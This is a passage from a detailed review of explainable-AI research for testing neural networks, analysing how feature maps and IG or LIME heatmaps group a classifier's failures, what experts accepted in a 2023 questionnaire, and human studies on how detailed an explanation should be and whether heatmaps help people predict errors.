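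In the paper's small example, GS(B, A) is 0.76. Shuffling the eight inputs among the clusters of B, while keeping the cluster sizes the same, gives an average of 0.69, which is only slightly lower. Much of the score comes from B4, which has only one input and so is perfectly pure after any shuffle.

### Why orientation and raw heatmaps score highest

The score for orientation is at least 0.82 in every column of the table. If about 90 per cent of the digits are in one orientation cell, chance alone explains the scores of 0.82 after projection. Chance would not fully explain IG's score of 0.94 on raw heatmaps unless the clusters also differ greatly in size.

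The number of clusters explains only a small part of the gap between raw and projected heatmaps. With equal-sized cells and equal-sized clusters, going from 19 clusters to 44 raises the chance score by 0.08, whereas IG's score for moves rises by 0.34. Clusters with only one input could explain much more, since each has a purity of 1. In an earlier chapter of the thesis, on a different tool, Zohdinasab notes that single-input cells "artificially decrease" the average impurity. About 40 per cent of the cells in that chapter had only one input. The chapter on high-level and low-level explanations does not report how many heatmap clusters had only one input, but raw heatmaps may well produce many, given the authors' worry about degenerate clusters.

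The published scores allow a rough check. If the clusters are unrelated to the map, the shortfall from a perfect score is (1 − S) times a factor that depends only on cluster sizes, so switching from projected to raw heatmaps should shrink the shortfall by the same proportion for every property.

For IG, the shortfall falls to a third of its previous size for both orientation (from 0.18 to 0.06) and moves (from 0.51 to 0.17), and to about 0.4 of its previous size for luminosity. For LIME, all three shortfalls fall to close to 0.6 of their previous size. The proportions for the reviews vary somewhat more, from about 0.4 to 0.56.

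Differences in cluster size would produce such similar proportions, but so could raw heatmaps that were more informative about all three properties to a similar degree. For chance to explain the whole effect, roughly 30 of IG's 44 raw clusters would have to contain just one digit. The list of cluster sizes would settle much of the question.

The paper's explanation, that raw heatmaps contain more information about orientation, could also be correct only because the heatmaps copy the shape of the drawn digit. IG gives black pixels no score when the baseline is black, so its heatmap preserves much of the digit's outline. Two 5s with the same lean would then have overlapping heatmaps even if the network ignored lean.

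Taking the larger of the two directions also complicates the comparison. After projection, IG's score rises from 0.40 for moves and luminosity to 0.55 when the map also includes orientation. The extra property splits some of the cells, which can never make a heatmap cluster purer. So the higher score must come from the opposite direction, in which the 31 map cells, some probably very small, are checked against the heatmap clusters.

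A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean closer agreement. Orientation's 0.94 might be entirely due to chance if one cell of the map holds most of the inputs and many clusters contain only one input. The lowest score, 0.39 for moves and luminosity against LIME's projected heatmaps, might reflect real agreement. Unrelated clusters of equal size would score only about 0.13 if the inputs were spread evenly across that map's 17 cells.

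### Correcting for chance

Statisticians have known for decades that the Rand index has this problem. The index is the share of all pairs of inputs that are together in both groupings or separate in both. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example with randomly chosen numbers, in which two unrelated groupings have a Rand index of 0.677. After a correction for chance, the value is −0.014.

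Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, give the general correction:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{expected score}}{1 - \text{expected score}}$$

After the correction, identical groupings still get 1, and unrelated groupings get 0 on average. The corrected score depends heavily on the expected score. For orientation and IG's raw heatmaps, it would be about 0.91 if the five cells held equal numbers of digits, about 0.6 if one cell held 90 per cent of them, and 0 if uneven cluster sizes raised the expected score to 0.94.

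The adjusted Rand index is the Rand index with the correction applied. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) explains that the expected score usually comes from random shuffles that keep the number and sizes of the clusters fixed. A negative value means less agreement than these shuffles produce on average.

The eight inputs of the small example form 28 pairs. A puts 7 of these pairs together, B puts 5 together, and 2 are together in both. Chance alone would produce 7 × 5 / 28 = 1.25 shared pairs. The adjusted Rand index compares the excess over chance with the largest possible excess, for which it uses the average of 7 and 5:

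$$\frac{2 - 1.25}{6 - 1.25} \approx 0.16$$

The same two groupings have a Gini similarity of 0.76.

However, the adjusted Rand index has the drawback that the authors wanted to avoid. Suppose five map cells hold 50 digits each, and the heatmaps divide each cell into ten clusters of five. The heatmap clusters never mix digits from different cells, but the adjusted Rand index is only about 0.12 because most pairs of digits that share a cell do not share a cluster.

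A one-way index that Warrens and van der Hoef also describe would suit the 2023 comparison better. It is the proportion of input pairs within the same heatmap cluster that also share a map cell, corrected for chance. The neat subdivision would get a perfect 1. Clusters with one input would not affect the numerator or the denominator, since they contain no pairs. In the small example, with B as the starting point, the index is 0.2. Its main weakness is that large clusters dominate the result, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the cluster's size.

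Two further comparisons, which the paper doesn't report, would help to interpret the scores. The first is between IG's groupings and LIME's, since these two low-level techniques might differ from each other as much as either differs from a feature map. The second is between repeated runs of the same technique. IG's heatmaps never change, but the number of clusters after the global projection varied between 17 and 20. If repeated runs had a similarity of only 0.7, an average of 0.65 between techniques would be little evidence that the techniques differ. The paper's code and data are public, so other researchers could make both comparisons.

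### What different groupings can show

Even a corrected score would only measure whether the techniques group failures alike. Low agreement would still matter in practice, because an engineer who groups failures by heatmap would compare different sets of images than one who groups them by map cell, and the two might form different theories about what went wrong.

Both theories could be wrong. Suppose the network misreads 5s because their upper part is nearly closed. Such 5s can be thin or bold, upright or leaning, so a feature map would scatter them over many cells. The gap also sits at slightly different pixels in each drawing, so the raw heatmaps could end up in different clusters too. The two methods would then group the failures differently, and neither would group them by their cause.

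High agreement would be equally inconclusive. Both techniques might group the 5s by slant even if slant had no effect on the network's output. One would do so because people chose slant as a property, and the other because heatmaps preserve the digit's outline.

Zohdinasab and colleagues describe the two levels as complementary, partly because they group inputs differently. Different groupings are not enough to show this, because a random sorting of the 250 digits would also differ from both and add nothing to either. Researchers would need evidence that each technique identifies some causes the other misses. The team did not know the true causes of their 500 failures, so they asked software engineering researchers which explanations seemed plausible.

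## Which explanations experts accepted: the 2023 questionnaire

Zohdinasab and colleagues put two questionnaires online, one about digits and one about film reviews. Each had ten questions, each about one failure. Software engineering researchers returned 29 digit questionnaires and 19 review questionnaires, giving 290 answers about digits and 190 about reviews. The same person could fill in both, so the 48 questionnaires may come from fewer than 48 people.

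### What the experts saw

All 20 failures were real inputs. The ten 5s came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whereas most of the 250 digits in the grouping comparison came from generators. The experts therefore didn't have to judge artificial images that may no longer be 5s. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, later found that this risk was considerable with a generator that, like Sinvad, used a variational autoencoder. In one of their settings, two human judges agreed that 73 of 99 misclassified images showed a digit, but only 36 of those 73 still showed the original digit. The drawback of using real 5s is that the two halves of the 2023 study describe rather different sets of failures.

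For each digit, the experts saw three explanations. The feature map gave the digit's values for luminosity, orientation and moves, while IG and LIME each showed a heatmap laid over a copy of the digit. For each review, the feature map gave the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs, while IG and LIME each showed a bar chart of up to ten words that contributed most to a positive or negative result.

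The question asked only for "a possible explanation", so experts could accept an explanation they thought unlikely. It also didn't specify which digit the computer had mistaken the 5 for, only that it was "another digit". An expert who assumed a 9 might accept a different explanation from one who assumed a 3.

### The answers

The table shows how many experts chose each explanation. Rows can add up to more than 29 or 19 because experts could choose several.

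| Question | Digits: feature map | IG | LIME | None | Reviews: feature map | IG | LIME | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
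| 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 71 | 87 | 64 | 108 | 74 | 125 | 60 | 25 |
| Share of answers | 24% | 30% | 22% | 37% | 39% | 66% | 32% | 13% |

In their abstract, Zohdinasab and colleagues report that experts considered none of the explanations useful in 28 per cent of cases. This figure combines both surveys (133 of 480 answers), but experts rejected every explanation in 37 per cent of answers about digits and 13 per cent of answers about reviews. The combined figure therefore depends on how many people returned each survey, and would have been 25 per cent with equal numbers. "Useful" also overstates what the surveys measured, because the experts did not have to do anything with the explanations.

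The 37 per cent is an average over ten digits, and the results varied widely between them. Only one of the 29 experts rejected all three explanations for one digit, while 17 did for another. Ten digits is also a small sample. If they are treated as a random sample from a larger set of misread 5s, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 26 to 48 per cent.

IG came first in both surveys, but its lead on the digits comes entirely from question 2. Over the other nine digits, experts chose the feature map 66 times, IG 64 times and LIME 59 times. IG's lead on the reviews is much more consistent, since it was the most popular explanation for nine of the ten. LIME's words appeared in the same kind of bar chart as IG's, so the format can't explain why experts chose IG's words twice as often.

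The feature map, the high-level technique, ranked between the two low-level techniques in both surveys. Neither level came out ahead, and the choice of technique mattered at least as much as the choice of level. The low level also had an advantage because it supplied two of the three explanations for every failure.

### Two digits and a review

Digit question 2 was the clearest success for any explanation, with 23 of the 29 experts choosing IG. Five chose the feature map, five chose LIME and one chose none. IG's heatmap marked the pixels that make the upper part of the 5 round and nearly closed. None of the feature map's three properties measures this trait. LIME also marks parts of the image, but it did no better than the feature map.

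On question 9, by contrast, only one expert chose IG, while nine chose LIME, five chose the feature map and seventeen chose none. IG therefore produced both the most and the least convincing explanations in the digit survey. The experts gave no written reasons, so it is unclear whether IG marked pixels that made no sense to them or whether no heatmap could have explained the digit.

Review question 8 shows that explanations at both levels can be acceptable for the same failure. The review was positive, but it contained the word "stupid", which IG marked as a reason for the negative result. The feature map showed that negative words outnumbered positive ones. Fourteen experts chose IG, 12 chose LIME, 11 chose the feature map and one chose none. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that experts recognised both the surplus of negative words and the effect of "stupid". The two explanations are compatible,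 since "stupid" is one of the negative words the feature map counted.

Reviews may also have been easier to explain because individual words already have meaning. A person can see at once how "stupid" might mislead a classifier, but has to see a dark pixel as part of a shape first. An explanation in words is low-level by the definition used here, yet it takes much less interpretation than a heatmap of a digit.

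### Do the two levels complement each other?

On the digits, experts chose only the feature map 36 times, only IG 58 times and only LIME 45 times. They chose the feature map together with IG 24 times, and together with LIME 14 times. Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that the levels are "highly complementary", because in most cases experts chose one level but not both.

That alone is weak evidence, because experts chose each explanation in less than a third of their answers and so would seldom have chosen two together even if the choices were independent. A better test compares the overlaps with those expected from independent choices. The expected numbers below are this report's own calculation.

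If choosing the feature map made an expert neither more nor less likely to choose IG, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{71 \times 87}{290} \approx 21$$

This formula treats all ten digits alike, although some explanations were much more popular for one digit than for another. A more detailed version calculates the expected overlap for each question and adds up the results. For question 2, for example, if experts chose IG and LIME independently, about four answers (23 × 5 / 29) would include both.

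The overlap between IG and LIME can be calculated from the published numbers. The feature map's total of 71 is possible only if three answers accepted all three explanations (36 + 24 + 14 − 3). Given IG's total of 87, this means eight answers accepted both IG and LIME.

| Pair of explanations | Chosen together | Expected from the totals | Expected question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map and IG | 24 | 21 | 19 |
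| Feature map and LIME | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| IG and LIME | 8 | 19 | 16 |

Chance could easily produce the feature map's overlaps with the two heatmaps. It would not easily produce the overlap between IG and LIME, which is half of what independent choices would give, or nearly three standard deviations lower. If techniques that are rarely chosen together complement each other, the complementary pair is IG and LIME, which are both low-level.

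In the same data, experts were no more likely to accept the feature map when they accepted neither heatmap. They accepted the feature map in 35 of the 143 answers where they accepted at least one heatmap (24 per cent), and in 36 of the 147 where they accepted neither (also 24 per cent). Excluding three answers that the published overlaps do not account for raises the second figure to 25 per cent.

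This still supports the modest claim that each level covered cases the other missed. Participants accepted at least one of the two heatmaps in 143 of the 290 answers, and adding the feature map raises that to 179. But adding LIME to the feature map and IG produces a larger gain, from 134 to 179. Any extra explanation that people sometimes accept will add some cases, whatever its level.

The experts' preferences varied with the digit, but they do not suggest that high-level feature maps explain one kind of failure and low-level heatmaps another. Zohdinasab and colleagues point out that experts preferred the feature map to IG for digits 1, 8 and 9, and IG to the feature map for digits 2, 5 and 7. Some of these differences are large, such as 12 to 2 for digit 1. However, there were also large differences between IG and LIME, which both produce heatmaps. Experts preferred LIME by 10 to 2 for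 digit 1, and IG by 15 to 2 for digit 5.

Part of the apparent complementarity also comes from experts disagreeing about the same failure. For digit 4, six experts chose the feature map, seven chose IG, five chose LIME and 14 chose none. Knowing that each explanation had a few supporters is little help to an engineer who has to explain that failure. More than half of the experts accepted the same explanation for only two of the ten digits, compared with eight of the ten reviews.

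On the reviews, experts more often accepted explanations from both levels. For the third review, all 19 experts accepted at least one explanation, 11 chose the feature map and 17 chose IG, so at least nine must have chosen both. The same calculation for all ten reviews gives at least 40 answers in which an expert chose both. Experts chose the feature map in 74 of the 190 answers, so they chose it without IG in at most 34.

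### How much an acceptance is worth

The experts' choices show which explanations they found plausible. The team did not test whether the explanations were correct, for example by removing "stupid" and running the review classifier again, so the most popular explanations are not necessarily the right ones.

The survey also included no false explanations as a control. Experts accepted LIME in 22 per cent of their answers about digits, but nobody knows how often they would have accepted a random heatmap, or the heatmap for a different image of a 5. If that rate were 20 per cent, LIME's result would mean almost nothing. A control is even more important for the film reviews, because even a random list of ten words from a review could easily contain one that sounds negative.

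*Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (2022) used such controls to test concept induction, a method that produces high-level explanations by looking for a named concept that fits one group of examples but not another. Crowd workers compared these explanations with partly random ones and with ones written by people. In an experiment on pictures of scenes, the workers considered the generated explanations more accurate than the partly random ones but less accurate than the human ones. In a second experiment, on a classifier's errors, the generated explanations again did worse than the human ones.

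The 2023 survey would have benefited just as much from including a human explanation. If most experts had also rejected a colleague's explanation of digit 9, the digit itself might be the problem. If they had accepted it, that would have shown that the three techniques missed something a person could see.

The explanations came in different formats, which makes it hard to compare the levels fairly. A heatmap is laid directly over the digit, while a luminosity value means little to someone who doesn't know what is normal for a 5. A feature map is designed to show where failures cluster among many inputs, but the survey reduced it to the coordinates of a single digit. Its 24 per cent therefore reflects how experts reacted to three numbers about one image, and they might have reacted differently to a full map showing the other failures.

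LIME's heatmaps vary from run to run, so the experts might have judged some digits differently if they had seen heatmaps from another run.

All the results come from two small networks and one class of input for each, 5s for the digit classifier and positive reviews for the review classifier. The surveys differed in the kind of input, the respondents, and how unusual the failures were, since the digit classifier was much more accurate. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap between 37 and 13 per cent.

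Zohdinasab and colleagues list several threats to validity, including the choice of properties for the feature maps, the settings of the techniques, the small number of techniques and tasks, and the randomness of some methods. They do not list the missing control, the different formats or the small number of failures that the experts judged.

### Since 2023

The 2023 paper announced a larger evaluation with more explanation techniques, clustering methods and tasks, and with experts from industry. As of late 2026, no such evaluation appears to have followed, and nobody seems to have repeated the questionnaire. In her 2024 thesis, Zohdinasab reports the same 48 questionnaires. Her plans for future work concern drones, better image generation and other uses of feature maps, rather than a larger study of explanations.

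The team ran another survey, this one with a control, but on a different question. *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2026) presents DeepTheia, a tool that builds feature maps without experts. It takes properties from the inner layers of a network and compresses them into two axes. Crowd workers saw four images from one cell of a map next to four from different cells, and decided which group was more alike. The survey collected 40 responses for handwritten digits and 40 for photographs. For each, 78 per cent of the judgements favoured the images from the same cell. For the digits, only 4 per cent favoured the mixed group, and most of the rest were that the groups were equally alike.

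People can therefore see that the images in a cell belong together, at least when the alternative is a group of images from cells that lie far apart. But they did not have to say what the images had in common, or whether it was related to the network's errors. DeepTheia's axes have no names either, so anyone who wants a high-level explanation must find the shared property by looking at the images. The 364 participants in the study by Maryam and colleagues also judged images rather than explanations. The 2023 questionnaire therefore remains the only direct evidence on whether people find high-level or low-level explanations of a network's errors more plausible.

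## Experiments that vary how fine or coarse an explanation is

The 2023 questionnaire could not isolate the effect of an explanation's level, because feature maps and heatmaps also differ in format and method. Other researchers have kept more of the explanation constant while varying its level of detail, or have had people judge both levels on the same images. They studied explanations of predictions in general, not only of failures, so their results apply only indirectly to failures such as a misread 5.

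### Concepts from crowd workers

Three researchers chose the properties for the digit maps, but Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021), in *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*, built a procedure for collecting concepts from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They looked at two dimensions of a concept, granularity and context. Granularity applies to the features of the data. For a photograph of a street, "wheel", "car" and "traffic" would be increasingly coarse concepts. Context applies to the individual examples in the data set.

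Further crowd experiments tested how such concepts affected people's ability to estimate a model's predictions. People estimated better when the explanations struck a balance between coarse and fine. This is some evidence for a middle level of detail, but that level depends on the concepts people supply for a particular data set, so the result doesn't give a general rule such as "name whole objects, not their parts".

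Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, combined the two levels. They had people name what they saw in the regions a heatmap marked, then gathered the names in a table for statistical analysis. For the misread 5, somebody could write "nearly closed loop". But the quality of the names depends on the heatmap. If it leaves the gap in the 5 unmarked, as IG does with a black baseline, people will name some other feature.

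### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the length of an explanation but kept its form the same. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Each explanation was a weighted list of things that might appear in a photograph. They found the weights by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs on photographs with labelled objects. This linear model resembles LIME's surrogate model, but it covers a whole category instead of the neighbourhood of one input.

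The instructions for participants included this example:

$$\text{golf course} = 2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71$$

Each word stands for 1 if the thing is in the photograph and 0 if it isn't. A photograph with only grass and sky scores 8.17 for "golf course". One with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 on a similar formula for "street", so the explanation gives "street" as the answer. Mistakes in reading the photograph can change the answer. Someone who overlooked the building would get 5.72 for "golf course". If buildings count in favour of "street", as one would expect, the "street" score would drop to 4.33 or less, and "golf course" would have the higher score.

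The experiment had 125 participants, all crowd workers, who guessed which of four scenes the network had chosen for a photograph. Three groups first ticked the concepts they saw in the photograph and watched the scores for the four scenes update. One group of 25 had 8 concepts, another group of 25 had 16, and a group of 50 had 32. The remaining 25 participants saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene. Most participants worked through ten photographs, but those with 32 concepts did five because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming.

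| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per photograph | Accuracy in predicting the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and led people to miss more concepts, but accuracy hardly changed. All four groups did much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The groups were small and accuracy varied widely within them, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. The real difference between the 8-concept and 32-concept groups could therefore be about ten points in either direction. The small advantage of concepts over examples could also easily be due to chance.

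Ramaswamy and colleagues also took each participant's answer to be the scene that scored highest given that person's ticks, rather than the person's own guess. The accuracy figures for concepts therefore measure how well people could give the formula correct facts, which is not quite the same as how well they understood the network.

The choice of photographs matters even more. The experiment included only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, pointed to the scene the network had chosen, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent. This removes the main benefit of a longer list, that it matches the network on more photographs, but the longer list still takes more time and attention. In ordinary use, the 8-concept list would point to the wrong scene more often than a longer list, even for someone who identified every concept correctly.

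### A bedroom in 37 concepts

One of the paper's examples shows the drawback of detail. The network labelled a photograph "bedroom", and the explanation for this label has 37 concepts. A bed adds 4.2 to the score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, sky adds 1.3 and a sofa subtracts 1.3. The list also includes sconces, ottomans and trays, and ends with a flower, which subtracts 0.1.

Most people could understand a version with only the bed, the coffee table and the sofa, since a coffee table and a sofa suggest a living room. The fourteen concepts at the end of the list each have a weight of 0.3 or less, but together they can raise the score by up to 1.5 or lower it by up to 1.8, depending on which are present. That could decide between two scenes with similar scores. Dropping these concepts makes the explanation easier to read but a worse match for the network.

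To see how people weigh this trade-off, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants a chart of correctness for explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts and asked which length they preferred. They defined correctness as the share of the network's predictions for which the explanation gives the highest score to the same scene. Longer explanations were generally more correct. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice, at 33 per cent, followed by 8 at 28 per cent and 32 at 21 per cent. Only 6 per cent chose 64, leaving 12 per cent who chose 4.

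The paper concludes that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds that existing methods used. This seems like sensible advice, but the limit comes mostly from people's stated preferences, not from a measurement of how many concepts they can handle. Accuracy on the prediction task hadn't dropped when explanations reached 32 concepts, and nobody did the task with 64. People's preferences might also change if the extra concepts increased correctness.

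An explanation can also match the network's outputs more closely without being faithful. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network with the same method but two collections of labelled photographs, they got very different concepts. For "hockey arena", one collection produced "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard", and the other produced "plaything" and "road". "Dog" was important for "corn field" with only one collection, where dogs appeared in 12 per cent of the photographs, compared with 0.5 per cent in the other.

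They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. For instance, the five most important concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on the intuitive idea that the network recognises a bathroom by first finding a toilet and a shower.

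Better concepts may ease the trade-off. To make concepts easier for people to understand, *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) uses a general image segmentation model to find them in photographs. It still measures how completely the concepts account for the network's output. In its experiments, some of them with people, the explanations were more precise and reliable than those from earlier concept methods.

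### Heatmaps and concept lists for the same images

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer concepts to heatmaps because concepts resemble human reasoning. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024), which uses a much larger set of ratings, suggests the opposite preference. It compared 20 explanation methods on 1,000 images from four data sets. Some methods produced heatmaps, and others produced lists of concepts from a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then uses them to choose a category.

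The researchers sampled 21 explanations for each image and collected five ratings of each explanation on six questions. Four questions asked whether the explanation matched the one the annotator would have given, whether it deserved trust, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of any background could understand it. The other two asked how much altering the image had changed the explanation. One covered slight alterations where the prediction was still good, so the explanation should have stayed much the same, and the other covered strong alterations where the prediction was bad, so a visible change was desirable.

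Heatmaps got better ratings on every question except the last. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may take less mental effort, but that changes are harder to notice when a heatmap is laid over a photograph. This exception is particularly relevant to failures, because an engineer who compares an input the network got right with a similar one it got wrong needs to see how the two explanations differ. Concept lists seem to make this easier.

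The study's 633,000 ratings came from 24 annotators, an average of about 26,000 each, and another 24 people might have rated the explanations differently. The comparison also varies both the network and the level of explanation, because the heatmaps explain different networks from the concept bottleneck model. Like the experts in the 2023 questionnaire, the annotators judged the explanations but did not have to use them.

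### A preference for too much precision

Concepts can also be shown as pictures. To explain a network's decision about one image, a program shows other images that activate the network in a similar way, and the viewer works out what they have in common. The more closely these images match the original image, the more specific the concept is.

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people appreciate explanations that use a more general concept. The 33 participants rated a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For an image of someone walking on the tracks, a precise explanation showed other people walking on tracks, while a general one showed people doing various things on tracks. Müller expected both to get high ratings, since being on the tracks is what makes the scene dangerous. But participants rated the general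 explanations lower, about as low as explanations in which everyone was doing the same wrong thing, such as standing instead of walking.

Because a person's action arguably does matter to their safety, Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, added a feature that clearly had no bearing on danger, the background of the scene. All 59 participants saw five concept images per decision and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. In some sets a feature was the same as in the original image, and in others it varied. If the background stays the same in all five images, the AI has probably relied on it and may fail at a different location, so a varied background is a better sign.

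Participants gave an average rating of 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied, which is reasonable because distance matters. The averages were 55.0 when the background was repeated and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants seemed indifferent to the background, with 40 of the 59 rating the two kinds of set within five points of each other, while 14 preferred the repeated background and 5 the varied one. When distance varied, participants on average favoured the repeated background, even though this combination suggests an AI that relies on the scenery instead of the danger.

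This happened even though an instruction video had warned participants that overly similar concept images raise doubts about whether the AI will cope with other images. Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question, whether the pictures showed the things that matter for danger, and ignored the rest. The participants were not railway or AI experts, and no real network was involved, so experts might do better with a real system. Still, the result is a problem for studies that measure explanation quality by asking which explanations people like, because people may like a very specific explanation without noticing that it is evidence of a fault.

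### Which level suits which question

These experiments don't identify a single best level of detail, partly because their participants did different tasks. The best level may differ between estimating an output, ticking objects in a photograph and rating clarity.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes choosing the level of explanation according to the user's question. If a network labels a photograph "husky", general dog features explain why it classified the animal as a dog. The fur pattern and blue eyes explain why it labeled the dog a husky rather than another breed. An engineer looking at the misread 5 is asking the second kind of question. Strokes shared by a 5 and a 9 are of little use, so the explanation needs enough detail to distinguish the two digits.

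The right level of detail probably also depends on the reader, but there is little evidence for this. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants knew little about machine learning, rating their experience at 2.5 out of 5 on average. The researchers expect that developers debugging a model might accept a longer list if it made the explanation more correct, but they did not test this.

Designers could let readers choose how much detail to see by making explanations interactive. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Interactivity x Explainability* with 24 people of varied expertise, using heatmaps, concepts and example-like prototypes in a bird identification task. Interactive explanations gave people more control and helped them find relevant information quickly, but also created difficulties. The researchers recommend carefully chosen default views and limits on what the explanation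 can display, so the designer still has to decide how much detail people see first.

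## Whether explanations help people predict or recognise a network's errors

The experts in the 2023 questionnaire only had to say whether an explanation seemed possible, which is a weak test. A stricter performance test checks whether people can guess the network's wrong output. If an explanation conveys why the network made an error, people who see it should guess correctly more often than people who don't. Someone who sees only the misread 5 might guess that the network output 3, 6 or 9. A heatmap that marks the nearly closed upper part should make 9 the obvious guess. Researchers can run this test without knowing the cause of the failure, because they can check each guess against the network's actual output.

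### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, asked 150 crowd workers to guess how a classifier had mislabelled photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. Workers saw a photograph with its correct label, were told that an algorithm had mistaken it for something else, and tried to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

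Some workers also saw five heatmaps of each photograph. Three came from ExtremalPerturb, which looks for a small part of the image that is enough to keep the network's output stable. These left 20, 40 and 50 per cent of the image visible. One came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to mark the regions that favoured the output. The last came from SmoothGrad, which makes many noisy copies of the image and averages their gradient heatmaps.

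In the first experiment, workers were right 73 per cent of the time with heatmaps and 81 per cent without. But the two conditions used different sets of 100 photographs, and most workers took part in both. The set shown without heatmaps contained more errors between look-alike categories, which were the easiest errors to guess. If both sets had contained the same mix of errors, accuracy without heatmaps would have been about 79 per cent, so the mix explains only a quarter of the gap.

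The second experiment removed both problems. Shen and Huang used 200 new photographs in both conditions and kept the two groups of workers separate. Five workers from each group judged each photograph. Accuracy was 63 per cent with heatmaps and 73 per cent without.

To find out where the heatmaps did harm, Shen and Huang sorted the errors into five types:

| Type of error | Experiment 1: with heatmaps | Without | Experiment 2: with heatmaps | Without | Photographs in experiment 2 |
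|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network seems to use only part of the object, such as a restaurant's dome that resembles a rickshaw's canopy | 77% | 76% | 57% | 52% | 44 |
| The network labels a different object in the photograph | 83% | 77% | 74% | 71% | 20 |
| The right and wrong categories look alike | 71% | 87% | 66% | 84% | 112 |
| The network seems to use the background, such as a bathroom that leads it to output "shower curtain" when no curtain is visible | 54% | 75% | 41% | 59% | 18 |
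| The label in the data set may itself be wrong | 71% | 78% | 67% | 77% | 6 |

The harm was concentrated in look-alike categories and background cues, the only two types with a statistically significant difference. Scores for both fell by 18 percentage points in the second experiment. Because more than half of the photographs showed look-alikes, they account for nearly all of the overall drop. The small gains for the first two types could be due to chance, although they would make sense, because a heatmap that covers the second object in a photograph nearly gives away the answer.

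The types are only a person's interpretation of each photograph. Nobody checked, for example, whether the network would stop predicting "shower curtain" if the bathroom were removed from the picture.

A bigger weakness is that Shen and Huang drew the four other options at random from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Suppose the photograph shows one breed of dog and the options are another breed, a teapot, a violin, a bus and a mushroom. Anyone would pick the other breed without knowing anything about the network, which probably explains why workers without heatmaps got 84 per cent of the look-alikes right. The heatmaps may have distracted workers from this strategy, for instance by making them look for an option that matched the shape of a marked patch. If all five options had been breeds of dog, workers without heatmaps would have found it much harder to guess, and the heatmaps might have helped.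 The experiments therefore show that heatmaps can make people guess worse, but not that they contain no information about the error.

Shen and Huang suggest three possible reasons for the result. The methods may not capture the network's behaviour well enough, heatmaps may be a poor way to convey it to people, or the methods may work badly on the inputs that the network gets wrong. Their data don't show which of these reasons apply. Testing the third, for example, would require comparing the results with those for photographs that the network classified correctly. Shen and Huang also acknowledge that workers saw all five heatmaps on one page, so a confusing one could have cancelled out the benefit of a good one.

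### Learning to predict the network on new images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could learn from heatmaps how a network behaves and apply this to new images. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the network's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Heatmaps appeared only during the study phase, because a heatmap shown during the test could reveal the answer.

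Each of the study's 1,150 participants saw only one kind of explanation. One comparison group saw no heatmaps. Another saw a map computed from the image without using the network, to check whether any coloured overlay would make people pay more attention.

There were three scenarios, each with two categories:

- *Huskies and wolves.* The network had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
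- *Leaves.* The network distinguished two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
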